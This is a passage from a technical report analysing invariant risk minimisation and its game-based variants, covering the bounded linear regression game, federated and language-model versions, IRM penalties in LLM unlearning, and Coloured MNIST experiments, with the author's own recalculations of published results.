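Suppose the limits are −2 and 2, all weights start at zero, and the features are uncorrelated, so each feature can be treated separately. Take a spurious feature whose least-squares coefficient is 0.9 in the first environment and −0.4 in the second. On its turn, each environment sets its weight so that the total weight is as close as possible to that environment's coefficient. The table shows this case and one in which the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.4.

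| Turn | Environment moving | Weights and total, coefficients 0.9 and −0.4 | Weights and total, coefficients 0.9 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 |
| 2 | second | 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 3 | first | 2 − 1.3 = 0.7 | 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 |
| 4 | second | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4 |
| 5 | first | no change | 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9 |
| 6 | second | no change | 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4 |
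| 7 | first | no change | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| 8 | second | no change | 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 |

When the best totals for the two environments have opposite signs, their weights end at opposite limits and cancel. The first environment would do better with a higher total and the second with a lower one, but neither weight can move any further. When the best totals have the same sign, only the first environment's weight ends at its limit. The second environment's weight can still adjust, so the total settles at 0.4, the best total for that environment.

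If a stable feature has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, the first environment sets its weight on that feature to 1. The total of the two weights is then already right for the second environment, so neither changes its weight again.

### The sign rule

Theorem 2 of *Linear Regression Games* states the general result. If a feature has least-squares coefficients a and b in the two environments, its total weight at equilibrium is

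- a, if a and b are equal;
- zero, if they have opposite signs;
- whichever is closer to zero, if they differ but have the same sign.

This is the same as taking the median of a, b and 0. Zero is special only because the limits are symmetric. With limits of −1 and 2, weights at opposite limits would add up to 1, and the game would favour coefficients near 1 instead.

The theorem assumes that the features have mean zero, that none is a linear combination of the others, and that both least-squares solutions lie within the limits. It also assumes that any feature whose coefficient differs between the environments is uncorrelated with every other feature. The squared error then splits into a separate term for each such feature, and the limits apply to each weight separately, so each of these features has its own small game, like those in the table.

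Theorem 3 shows that full minimisation in turns reaches this equilibrium whichever environment moves first. Ahuja and colleagues show that each environment needs at most twice the limit divided by the smallest non-zero gap between the two environments' coefficients. For the examples in the table, this bound is about 3.1 and 8 turns, and each environment actually needs 2 and 4. With finite data, even a stable feature might have estimated coefficients of 1.00 and 0.98. The rule would choose 0.98, which does little harm, but the bound would rise to 200 turns.

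Suppose that a hidden variable influences both the label and the spurious features, and that the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other and are not effects of the label. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the game's equilibrium is then closer to the correct rule than ERM is, for all but exceptional mixes of data from the two environments. If every spurious coefficient also changes sign between the environments, the game recovers the correct rule exactly. IRM has no such guarantee with two environments and many spurious features.

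With more than two environments, the total weight is the median of all the coefficients, with zero added to the list if the number of environments is even. Ahuja and colleagues say that the game keeps its advantage over ERM in this setting, but the advantage can disappear with three environments. In an example constructed for this report, a spurious feature has coefficients 0.45, 0.4 and −0.4 and the same variance in each environment. The game gives it a weight of 0.4, while ERM on equal amounts of data gives it the average, 0.15. Adding an environment can also restore a spurious feature's weight. Coefficients of 0.9 and −0.4 give a total weight of zero, but a third environment with a coefficient of 0.5 raises the total to 0.5.

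The requirement that features be uncorrelated is hard to meet, since an effect of the label is normally correlated with the label's causes. Ahuja and colleagues show that if the features have the same covariances in both environments, a different learning procedure, mirror descent, still reaches an equilibrium. They extend this to some cases of unequal covariances, but the proof uses an inequality that does not hold for all vectors.

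Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, use the bounded game to explain individual predictions of a model whose workings are unknown. They add random noise to an input, record how the model's output changes, and resample these perturbed copies to form two environments. The noise is independent for each feature, so the features are uncorrelated, as the sign rule requires. A feature gets no weight in the explanation if its estimated effects in the two environments have opposite signs. Otherwise, it gets the estimate closer to zero.

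Dhurandhar and colleagues compared the method with existing ones on accuracy and stability. It did better in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5. Experts at a financial company also judged its explanations of a fraud detector sensible in 913 of 1,000 cases. However, both environments are samples from the same set of perturbed inputs, so they differ only by chance. The rule therefore filters out unreliable estimates here, rather than features that change between real data sources.

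### Why the bounded game did well on linear data

Ahuja and colleagues tested the game on a stable feature X₁, which causes the label, and a spurious feature X₂, which the label causes. The correct weights are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. The two features are correlated, which violates the theorem's assumption. The error in the table is the squared distance from the correct weights.

| Method | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Error |
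|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded game, limits ±2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Bounded game, limits ±5 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Unbounded game | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| ERM | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| IRM | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The wider limits give nearly the same weights but take more steps to reach them. Replacing the limits with a penalty on large weights removed almost all of the benefit, with errors of 0.83 and 0.87 for the two penalties tested. IRM was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its original code chooses hyperparameters using a separate validation environment. With only two environments, Ahuja and colleagues had to use held-out training data instead.

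The choice of noise levels explains why the bounded game's result looks like near-perfect removal of a spurious feature (the report's own calculation). The noise in the label had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2 in the other. Suppose X₂ is the label plus noise. If the label noise has variance s and the noise in X₂ has variance t, least squares puts a weight of s/(s + t) on X₂ and t/(s + t) on X₁. With t = 1, the weight on X₂ is 0.04 in the low-noise environment and 0.80 in the high-noise one. ERM on equal amounts of data from both gives 0.67, as in the table.

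The bounded game is solvable in this case even though the features are correlated. At equilibrium the two total weights must add up to 1, because otherwise both environments could gain by changing the weight on X₁ in the same direction. The weight on X₂ then follows the sign rule and takes the smaller value, 0.04. The game therefore returns the ordinary regression of the quiet environment, which happens to put very little weight on X₂.

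In the original three-variable example, the noise variances are 10 and 20. The same calculation gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the bounded game, barely below the 0.94 from ERM. IRM's exact constraint would reduce this weight to zero.

Ahuja and colleagues also ran tests with five stable and five spurious features. The table gives errors with 1,000 samples, measured as before.

| What varies between environments | Hidden variable | Bounded game | IRM | Invariant causal prediction | ERM |
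|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the label | no | 0.03 | 3.04 | 5.00 | 4.51 |
| Noise in the label | yes | 0.05 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 4.35 |
| Noise in the spurious features | no | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 1.12 |
| Noise in the spurious features | yes | 0.55 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 1.19 |

When there is no hidden variable, treating the features as five separate pairs gives predicted errors of about 0.01 and 0.40 for the bounded game, close to the reported 0.03 and 0.43. The second error is larger because the smaller spurious coefficient is 0.2 in that case instead of 0.04. So unless the coefficients have opposite signs, the game succeeds here because the spurious feature is nearly useless for prediction in one environment.

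The bounded game did very badly with few samples. In the third setting with 100 samples, its error was 7.98, compared with 1.16 for ERM and 5 for a model with all weights at zero. Ahuja and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, so smaller datasets meant fewer updates, which may partly explain the high error.

### What happens without limits

If the weights are unbounded and each environment fully minimises its loss on its turn, the sum of the weights never converges. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.4, it alternates between those two values, so the final model depends on which environment moved last. The first environment's weight grows by 0.5 each round (0.9, 1.4, 1.9 and so on), while the second's falls by the same amount.

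Small gradient steps give a different result, which makes the role of the limits clearer (the report's own derivation). Let v be the average of E linear classifiers, and let η be the step size. Changing the weights of one classifier changes the average by only 1/E as much, so the gradient of environment e's loss with respect to its own weights is ∇Rₑ(v)/E. Its update is therefore

wₑ ← wₑ − (η/E)·∇Rₑ(v),

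and the effect on the average is

v ← v − (η/E²)·∇Rₑ(v).

This is the same update that ordinary training would make to a single linear classifier on a batch from environment e, with step size η/E². It depends only on v, not on how v is divided among the classifiers. With two environments, taking turns is therefore ERM on alternating batches with a quarter of the step size. If the model adds the classifiers instead of averaging them, the step size is also the same as in ERM.

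If the average changes only after every environment has moved, as in the published pseudo-code, the combined update is

v ← v − (η/E²)·Σₑ∇Rₑ(v),

which is a single gradient step on the total training loss. The argument also covers V-IRM with linear classifiers. Its representation receives gradients only through the averaged classifier, so the whole network trains as it would under ERM, with smaller steps for the classifier.

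For example, two environments might have coefficients of 0.9 and −0.4. If each turn moves the total a tenth of the way to the coefficient of the environment taking that turn, the total settles into a cycle between about 0.22 and 0.28, around the ERM value of 0.25. If each turn moves it the whole way, the total alternates between −0.4 and 0.9.

Meanwhile, the individual weights move further apart. In the version that adds them, with limits of ±2, the first environment's weight reaches its limit after about 28 rounds. Until then, the bounded game behaves exactly like ERM. Once that weight can no longer move, the second environment keeps lowering the total until its own weight reaches its limit and the total is zero. The table of results for two features is consistent with this. Ahuja and colleagues trained with small alternating gradient steps, and without limits the game gave the same weights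 as ERM to two decimal places.

Several changes to the training procedure can break the equivalence:

- **Limits on the weights.** They stop one classifier while the others continue to move, as in the example.
- **Nonlinear classifiers.** How a gradient step changes a network's output depends on that network's hidden weights, so the average output alone no longer determines the next step.
- **Separate optimiser state.** Optimisers such as Adam scale each step using a record of past gradients, and each classifier has its own record.
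- **Full minimisation on each turn.** The total then jumps between the environments' own solutions instead of staying near the ERM solution.

The choice of optimiser could have a large effect. An appendix to *Linear Regression Games* analyses a rule under which each environment changes a weight by a fixed amount, using only the sign of the gradient. When the total weight lies between the two environments' coefficients, their steps are equal and opposite, so the total stays where it is. If the total starts at zero, it would stay near zero with coefficients of 0.9 and −0.4, and would rise to about 0.4 and stop there with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.4. The sign rule produces these outcomes without limits on the weights. An optimiser that largely cancels out the size of the gradients might behave somewhat similarly, but this isn't guaranteed.

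### Oscillation and the stopping rule

In the image experiments in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, which used neural networks, training accuracy did not settle. When Ahuja and colleagues trained F-IRM on Coloured Fashion-MNIST, which replaces digits with pictures of clothing, accuracy first rose and then oscillated between about 88% and 75%. The model's predictions were strongly correlated with colour when accuracy was at 88% and almost uncorrelated with it at 75%.

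They explain this by considering each classifier separately. Both receive the same error signal, the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities, but each on its own environment's data. In the high-accuracy phase, most errors occur on images whose colour is misleading. On the first environment's turn, these errors make its classifier counteract colour, so the averaged model depends on colour less. The second environment has more images in which colour helps. On its turn, the errors on those images strengthen the use of colour again, and accuracy returns to the higher level.

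The oscillation is weak at first because the model still misclassifies many images that colour could help it get right, so the second environment's updates dominate. Once the model classifies most of those images correctly, the errors on them shrink. By then, the first classifier has built up enough weight against colour to make a visible difference on its turn.

Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy phase of the cycle. They first train for at least one pass over the data, so that the oscillation is stable, and then stop as soon as training accuracy falls below a threshold, which they choose from a plot of training accuracy.

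This rule uses no test data, but it depends on knowing that lower training accuracy means the model relies less on colour. On a dataset with an unknown spurious feature, a fall in accuracy could equally mean that the model has stopped using a useful feature. The resulting model also comes from partway through a cycle. The next turn would lower one environment's loss, so the classifiers have not reached an equilibrium, and Theorem 1 does not apply to their average.

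The sign rule is unlikely to explain why the game worked on Coloured MNIST. Colour usually agrees with the label in both training environments, so its coefficient is positive in both. In the version with one bit for shape and one for colour, the bounded linear game ends with weights of 0.30 on shape and 0.51 on colour, compared with 0.29 and 0.60 under ERM (this report's own calculation, using squared error). The prediction still follows colour whenever the two disagree, so test accuracy would be 10%, as under ERM, whereas F-IRM reached about 60%. More likely explanations are the nonlinear classifiers, the optimiser and the choice of when to stop training, but these experiments do not separate their effects.

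### Parallel updates and a memory of past classifiers

Oscillation and turn-taking are especially inconvenient in federated learning, where many devices or institutions train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each participant, called a client, can serve as an environment. *FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) adapts the ensemble game to this setting with three changes.

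The first is to let all clients update their classifiers at the same time, because the time for one round grows in proportion to the number of clients when they take turns. In a test on Coloured MNIST with two to ten clients, the number of communication rounds rose sharply with the number of clients under turn-taking but not under parallel updates, which gave similar or better test accuracy.

To reduce the oscillation, each client keeps a buffer of its recent classifiers, and the other clients respond to the average of these as well as to the current one. A sudden change by one client then affects the others less. With a buffer of five, the oscillation on Coloured MNIST occurred about once every 50 rounds instead of at every step, which makes it easier to choose a stopping point.

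The formula Gupta and colleagues print for this objective counts each opponent twice, because it adds the opponent's past average to its current classifier but still divides by the number of clients. Suppose two clients each have an average label of 3 and each choose one number. Under the printed formula, both settle on 2, and the model predicts 2 instead of 3. Replacing the current classifier with the past average would avoid this, and their description in words is closer to that version.

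The third change speeds up V-IRM by having clients compute the gradient for the representation on all their data instead of a small batch. The server then combines these gradients. Together with the buffer, this change reached higher accuracy in fewer rounds than V-IRM.

These changes had little effect on final accuracy. Gupta and colleagues compared four versions of the game, each with turn-taking and with parallel updates. On Coloured MNIST, all eight scored between 63.8% and 68.3% in the test environment, while federated averaging, the standard method, scored 12.5%. On Coloured Fashion-MNIST, they scored between 68.4% and 71.8%, compared with 13.3% for federated averaging. On CIFAR-10 photographs with black patches as the spurious feature, the parallel versions scored between 49.6% and 52.1%, compared with 13.1%.

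The training accuracies suggest that at least one version relies on the spurious feature, although Gupta and colleagues conclude from the high test accuracies that none does. The best version on Coloured MNIST, V-IRM with parallel updates, scored 68.3% on test data but only 52.9% on training data. This report calculates from these figures, and from how often colour agrees with the label in each environment, that the model was right on about 50% of images whose colour agreed with the label and 70% of those whose colour did not. A classifier that used only shape would do equally well on both. This model had learned to predict somewhat against colour, which helps in a test environment where colour is reversed but would hurt where colour agrees with the label. On Coloured Fashion-MNIST, training and test accuracies were closer together.

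Gupta and colleagues also tested letting each client take more gradient steps before communicating, which brings its update closer to a true best response. Test accuracy fell as the number of local steps increased. When each client used all its data for every update, F-IRM converged smoothly, but to a model with lower test accuracy than the standard procedure gave. They cite *Linear Regression Games* as guaranteeing convergence and good generalisation in this case, although its theorems cover bounded linear models, not neural networks. If reaching an equilibrium produced invariance, more exact responses and smoother convergence should have raised test accuracy. The fall in accuracy fits better with the view that the game's results on coloured images depend on stopping at a favourable point in the cycle.

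## Round-robin training of language models

Text comes from many sources, such as encyclopaedias, emails and court opinions, and each could serve as an environment. Maxime Peyrard and colleagues presented *Invariant Language Modeling* at a conference in December 2022. They adapted V-IRM, the version of the ensemble game with a trained representation, to language models and called the result an invariant language model, or iLM.

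Peyrard and colleagues continued training two existing masked language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards. These models learn by predicting words hidden from a passage. The body of each model turns the passage into features, and the head turns the features into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. In IRM's terms, the body is the representation Φ and the head is the classifier w.

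### The training schedule

iLM has one head per environment, and every head starts as a copy of the pretrained one. The environments take turns, and each turn has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of text from the environment.
2. Run the batch through the body and all the heads, average the heads' scores, and apply the softmax.
3. Compute the ordinary loss on the hidden words.
4. Take a gradient step on the body and on this environment's own head, leaving the other heads as they are.

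The printed formula adds the heads' scores, but the paper's text and the notes to the published code, *invariant language models*, describe an average. Averaging also fits the start of training better, when the heads are identical, because it gives the pretrained model's predictions, whereas adding the scores would make the model far too confident.

Peyrard and colleagues say that their method, iLM, does not require changing the local loss. It scores each batch with the same cross-entropy as ordinary training, without an invariance penalty like the one in IRMv1. Unlike in ordinary training, the prediction comes from all the heads, and the gradient updates only one of them.

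iLM's schedule also differs from V-IRM's. iLM updates the body on every batch to reduce the loss of the environment that supplied the batch, whereas V-IRM updates the representation separately on the total loss. Peyrard and colleagues found iLM's schedule more stable, but it departs from the game in Theorem 1, in which the environments control only their classifiers.

With linear classifiers and small, plain gradient steps, round-robin training is equivalent to ERM with smaller steps for the classifier. The equivalence is not exact for DistilBERT and RoBERTa, whose heads contain a nonlinear layer, but better results from iLM could still have causes other than invariance.

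Peyrard and colleagues call the extra computation negligible because a head is much smaller than the body. Whether that is true depends on whether the heads share the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores. In the base version of RoBERTa, that matrix has about 39 million entries, nearly a third of the model's parameters, so eleven separate copies would be several times larger than the body.

### Two baselines with several heads

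Besides ERM with a single head, Peyrard and colleagues tested two baselines that also have one head per environment:

- **Separate heads (mtLM).** Each environment trains its own head and the shared body, as if the environments were different tasks.
- **All heads updated (ensLM).** The model averages the heads' scores, as in iLM, but every batch updates all the heads.

Both baselines draw batches from each environment in turn, as iLM does, so every environment supplies the same number of batches however much text it contains. Peyrard and colleagues do not say how ERM samples its batches. If ERM samples at random from the pooled text, the larger environments dominate its training, and iLM could outperform it only because iLM rebalances the data.

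The all-heads baseline is a useful control for rebalancing (this report's own argument). If its heads start as identical copies, as iLM's do, every batch gives them identical updates, so they remain identical and act as one head. The baseline is then ERM on equal numbers of batches from each environment, except that the head's step size may differ. Any advantage iLM has over it must come from something other than rebalancing.

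### Wikipedia with and without HTML

In the first experiment, one environment was 60,000 clean Wikipedia articles and the other was 60,000 different articles with their full HTML code. The test set was 25,000 sentences of clean Wikipedia text. Peyrard and colleagues expected ERM to fit the HTML, and iLM to ignore it because it does not carry over to the clean articles.

They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per hidden word. A model that always narrows the hidden word to ten equally likely options has a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. With DistilBERT, iLM reached 4.43 and ERM 4.71. The pretrained model had scored 14.43, so most of the improvement came from further training on Wikipedia with either method. But iLM was consistently better. For any given model, learning rate and number of steps, the estimated probability that it beat ERM was above 0.95.

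An HTML page has more lines than a clean article, so pooled training could include more HTML than clean text. Peyrard and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of lines, and iLM still performed better almost every time. Rebalancing is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its advantage.

The experiment is still a weak test of invariance, because the test data come from one of the two training environments. A model could do well on clean articles by learning both kinds of page and recognising which one it is reading. Testing on held-out HTML pages as well would help to show whether a model had learned to ignore HTML or had simply trained better, since it should do worse than ERM on those pages only in the first case.

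### Gendered words in unequal amounts

In the second experiment, Peyrard and colleagues divided Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, into two parts. They left one part unchanged and swapped the gendered words in the other, so that, for example, "he" became "she" and "actress" became "actor". They also varied the relative sizes of the two parts.

To measure bias, they hid a gendered word in a test sentence and compared the model's probabilities for the male and female versions. If the female version gets a share q of their combined probability, the bias is

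1 − H(q),

where H is the binary entropy in bits. The bias is 0 when both versions are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain of one. They left out sentences with more than one gendered word, because another such word could legitimately reveal the answer.

The table gives the average bias. Before this training, it was 0.39 for DistilBERT and 0.46 for RoBERTa.

| Model and method | Swapped part 25% as large | 50% | 75% | 100% |
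|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, ERM | 0.372 | 0.358 | 0.326 | 0.308 |
| DistilBERT, separate heads | 0.363 | 0.352 | 0.308 | 0.328 |
| DistilBERT, all heads updated | 0.322 | 0.350 | 0.324 | 0.315 |
| DistilBERT, iLM | 0.309 | 0.322 | 0.318 | 0.309 |
| RoBERTa, ERM | 0.317 | 0.305 | 0.273 | 0.259 |
| RoBERTa, separate heads | 0.308 | 0.299 | 0.271 | 0.260 |
| RoBERTa, all heads updated | 0.291 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.271 |
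| RoBERTa, iLM | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.271 | 0.267 |

ERM needs the two parts to be about equal in size, while iLM's bias hardly depends on their sizes. Peyrard and colleagues report that iLM needs a swapped part only 10% as large to match ERM on balanced data. This could be useful in practice because it avoids producing a full swapped copy of a corpus. The two methods had almost the same overall perplexity on Wikitext-2.

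But rebalancing the data could also explain this pattern. When the swapped part is a quarter of the size of the other (25%), pooled training uses four unchanged passages for every swapped one, while round-robin training uses equal numbers of each. With DistilBERT, iLM's bias at 25% is 0.309, almost the same as ERM's on balanced data. The all-heads baseline also trains on equal batches, and at 25% it achieves about four fifths of iLM's bias reduction relative to ERM with DistilBERT and nearly all of it with RoBERTa. At 50% with DistilBERT, iLM's bias is 0.028 lower than this baseline's, but the margin of error on each figure is about 0.03.

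Neither method gets close to an invariant prediction. A sentence with its only gendered word hidden looks the same in both environments, but the more likely answer is reversed. The only invariant prediction is therefore an even split, which has a bias of zero. A bias of 0.31 corresponds to a split of about 82 to 18. These averages include runs of only ten steps, so they probably understate what longer training achieves.

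Even a bias of zero would not prove that the game removed it. The gender correlations have opposite signs in the two environments, so both the sign rule for the bounded linear game and ERM on equal batches would remove them. Swapping the words in only a quarter of the second environment's sentences would be more informative. A context that favours "he" would then favour it in both environments, though less strongly in the second. ERM on equal batches would keep the bias, but an invariant predictor would still have to drop it.

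### Natural domains in the Pile

The third experiment used domains from the Pile, a large collection of text from varied sources. Peyrard and colleagues trained on eleven of them, including patents, court opinions, European Parliament proceedings, books and mathematics problems. They say they held out nine others for testing, but their appendix lists only seven, including computer code, emails and medical papers.

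They measured perplexity on 10,000 sentences from each domain. They also tested the models on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks scored out of 100. The table gives the results for DistilBERT.

| Method | Perplexity, training domains | Perplexity, new domains | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.02 | 31.52 | 72.12 |
| Separate heads | 22.73 | 31.16 | 72.22 |
| All heads updated | 22.31 | 32.80 | 72.34 |
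| iLM | 20.25 | 30.32 | 72.45 |

iLM has the best score in every column, and its advantage in perplexity is statistically significant in both kinds of domain. The GLUE scores are within 0.33 points of each other.

An invariant predictor should give up some accuracy in familiar environments to be more reliable in new ones. But iLM's perplexity was 22% lower than ERM's in the training domains and only 4% lower in new domains, so the perplexity gap between training and new domains grew from 5.5 with ERM to 10.1 with iLM. Most of the measured benefit is therefore not the kind that invariance is supposed to provide. This does not prove that iLM kept the spurious features, since a method can improve training in several ways at once.

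Rebalancing could explain much of the gain in the training domains. The test uses the same number of sentences from each domain, which favours methods that also train on the domains equally. The all-heads baseline improves by 3.7 points in the training domains, compared with 5.8 for iLM. In the new domains, however, it does worse than ERM, possibly because equal batches give more weight to unusual sources, such as mathematics problems, and less to general web text, which resembles some of the test domains.

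iLM beats the all-heads baseline by 9% in the training domains and 8% in the new ones, and rebalancing does not explain this advantage. This is the best evidence that updating one head at a time has some benefit.

### Smaller steps for the averaged head

Updating one head at a time also slows training, because each step moves the average of n heads only 1/n as far as it would if all of them received the same update. With eleven environments, a run of 5,000 batches gives each head about 455 updates, compared with 5,000 in the all-heads baseline.

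iLM therefore changes the pretrained head slowly while the body continues to learn at the full rate. This might preserve useful knowledge from pretraining or limit overfitting, whether or not the heads compete. The HTML experiment is consistent with this explanation. The few runs in which ERM matched or beat iLM had fewer than 50 steps, when a slowly changing head would be a disadvantage.

Peyrard and colleagues used the same two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00005, for every method, so they did not test this possibility. A direct control would be the all-heads baseline with the learning rate of its heads divided by n. Its averaged head would then move at roughly the same speed as iLM's, but its heads would remain identical. If iLM still did better, the reason would have to be that its heads can differ. Another reason to check such settings is that Zhang and colleagues found that smaller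 batches improved results in IRM, and that earlier work had long overlooked the effect of batch size.

Peyrard and colleagues attribute the advantage over the all-heads baseline to competition between environments. They support this mainly by comparing all 1,320 results for each method, matched by experiment and settings. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how likely one competitor is to beat another.

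| Comparison | Estimated probability that the first wins |
|---|---|
| iLM against ERM | 0.74 |
| iLM against separate heads | 0.97 |
| iLM against all heads updated | 0.63 |
| All heads updated against ERM | 0.72 |
| Separate heads against ERM | 0.08 |

Giving each environment its own head does not help by itself. Averaging the heads and taking turns account for most of the success against ERM, and updating one head at a time adds less. The figure of 0.63 has a margin of error of 0.10 and is higher than expected from the two probabilities against ERM. Those would give about 0.53 if each method had a single strength, as the Bradley–Terry model normally assumes (the report's own calculation).

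The comparison also depends heavily on the gender experiment, which supplied 960 of the 1,320 results because Peyrard and colleagues ran it with eight different relative sizes, most of them unbalanced. The probabilities measure how often a method wins, not by how much.

### When the text reveals its environment

IRM's constraint does not rule out spurious features if the representation also encodes the environment. This is a particular problem with text, because a short passage often reveals its source. For example, HTML contains tags, and patents are written in a very different style from emails.

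To check that iLM does not lose everything when its environments share no vocabulary, Peyrard and colleagues trained a multilingual version of RoBERTa on 10,000 English and 10,000 Farsi Wikipedia articles. Perplexity on a mixed test set fell from 14.56 to 6.44. They suggest that the body may have learned to recognise the two languages and treat them separately. If so, the model improved by learning more about each environment rather than by keeping only what the two share.

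To examine the heads, Peyrard and colleagues randomly split a collection of emails and a collection of medical abstracts each in half, then trained iLM with the four halves as environments. The heads drifted apart during training, but two heads from the same collection stayed much closer than two from different collections, so the heads retain information about their environments. The drift is not evidence that the average has become invariant, because the individual classifiers in the unbounded linear game also move apart while their average behaves as it would under ERM.

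### Model size and the choice of environments

Peyrard and colleagues tested only small models and warn that much larger ones might behave differently. Their published code supports only DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on a single GPU. Most of their results are on predicting hidden words, a task that allows controlled tests but is somewhat removed from practical uses.

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz considers a more general objection based on scale: with enough data, the training set might include every correlation in every environment, and a model would then need no separate principle of invariance. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so people always use models partly outside their training conditions. This supports studying generalisation in large models, but does not show that iLM would help them.

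How to choose the environments is also unresolved. Sheth and colleagues note in their survey that this choice determines which relations count as spurious for iLM. Peyrard and colleagues make the same point and add that creating as many environments as possible is not sensible. They take the small gains on GLUE as a sign that the Pile's domains are a poor split for those tasks. That may be right, but the gains would also be small if the method itself did little for those tasks.

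### The IRM penalty in machine unlearning

A more recent use of IRM with language models relies on the penalty instead of the game. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies IRM to unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The removal is often temporary, because further training (fine-tuning) can bring the knowledge back even when the new data are unrelated to it.

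Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) treats fine-tuning datasets as environments and adds an IRMv1 penalty for each one to an existing unlearning loss. The penalty for a dataset is zero when the language model could not lower its loss on that dataset by becoming uniformly more or less confident.

They tested ILU on removing hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with seven billion parameters. They added the penalty to two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. RMU pushes the model's features for the unwanted text towards random values, and NPO trains the model to treat that text as a bad answer. Then they fine-tuned each model on six ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and classifying news.

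Forget quality in the table is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong. The last column shows its average over the six tasks and three points during fine-tuning.

| Method | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Average during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| RMU with penalty, three datasets | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| RMU with penalty, one dataset | 0.68 | 0.65 |
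| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| NPO with penalty, three datasets | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| NPO with penalty, one dataset | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The penalty preserved almost all of the unlearning and hardly affected how well the models learned the new tasks. In a test with Llama-3-8B, NPO with the penalty was as resistant to fine-tuning as TAR, a method based on meta-learning. Training took about 15 minutes for NPO alone, about 2 hours for NPO with the penalty, and 124 hours for TAR.

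Using a single dataset, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, worked at least as well as using three datasets together. This makes invariance across environments an unlikely explanation for why the method works, because with one environment, any classifier that is optimal there satisfies the IRM constraint. Wang and colleagues suggest that three datasets make the optimisation harder because the unlearning has to be compatible with several directions of fine-tuning at once.

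They also compared the directions in which the models' weights moved. After NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the change that unlearning had made (the cosine between the two changes was −0.41). With the penalty, the two changes were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.09). This helps explain why the knowledge did not return, but not why a penalty on the model's overall confidence should have this effect.

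The penalty protected less well against deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge. After training on 60 examples of the removed material, RMU's forget quality fell from 0.68 to 0.36 without the penalty, and to 0.54 with it. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss, did better, with a fall from 0.66 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues think their penalty probably makes the loss smoother too. If so, its success is evidence for a useful form of regularisation rather than for the theory behind IRM.

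### Invariance in reward models

Researchers have also sought invariance in reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes DIAL, a method that learns from labelled preferences in one domain and unlabelled text in another. Because DIAL uses data from the target domain, it is domain adaptation rather than IRM.

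One test of DIAL used a planted spurious feature. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which came from the same category. If that category is fruit in all the labelled data, "choose whatever is not a fruit" works as well as finding the odd one out. When the main category changed, a reward model trained only on the labelled data often scored no better than chance (one in five). DIAL learned the intended rule without seeing any labels for the new category.

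## Tests in which the spurious feature was planted

On natural data, a model can lose accuracy in a new environment for many reasons, and nobody knows how accurate the best stable predictor would be. Researchers avoid both problems by planting a spurious feature and choosing how often it agrees with the label in each environment. They then know which feature a model should ignore and roughly how accurate the model could be without it.

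They can also work out how much a trained model relies on the planted feature. For Coloured MNIST, let a be the model's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and d its accuracy on the other images. If colour agrees with the label on a share p of the images in an environment, the model's overall accuracy there is

p·a + (1 − p)·d.

A model's accuracy in two environments with different p determines a and d. A model that ignores colour has a = d, and one that predicts from colour alone has a = 100% and d = 0%.

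In a planted test, the experimenter also makes the environments differ in the way IRM requires, so success doesn't mean that a method will work on natural data. But a method that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to do better when the spurious features are unknown.

### Regression with known weights

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRM this way on the eight regression problems described earlier, and found that IRMv1 estimated the weights most accurately in all eight. The noise that changed between environments was in the label in half of the problems and in the label's effects in the other half. They drew the true weights at random, so they could measure separately the error in the learned weights on the causes and how far the weights on the effects were from zero. They chose λ using the noisiest of the three training environments, so the result did not depend on data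 from a separate test environment.

IRM had a smaller lead over ERM in the later comparison with the bounded linear game, which used only two environments.

### The first Coloured MNIST results

Arjovsky and colleagues also trained small neural networks on Coloured MNIST, ten times with each method. Colour agrees with the label on 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments and on 10% of test images. The table gives the mean accuracy and its standard deviation, in percent.

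| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

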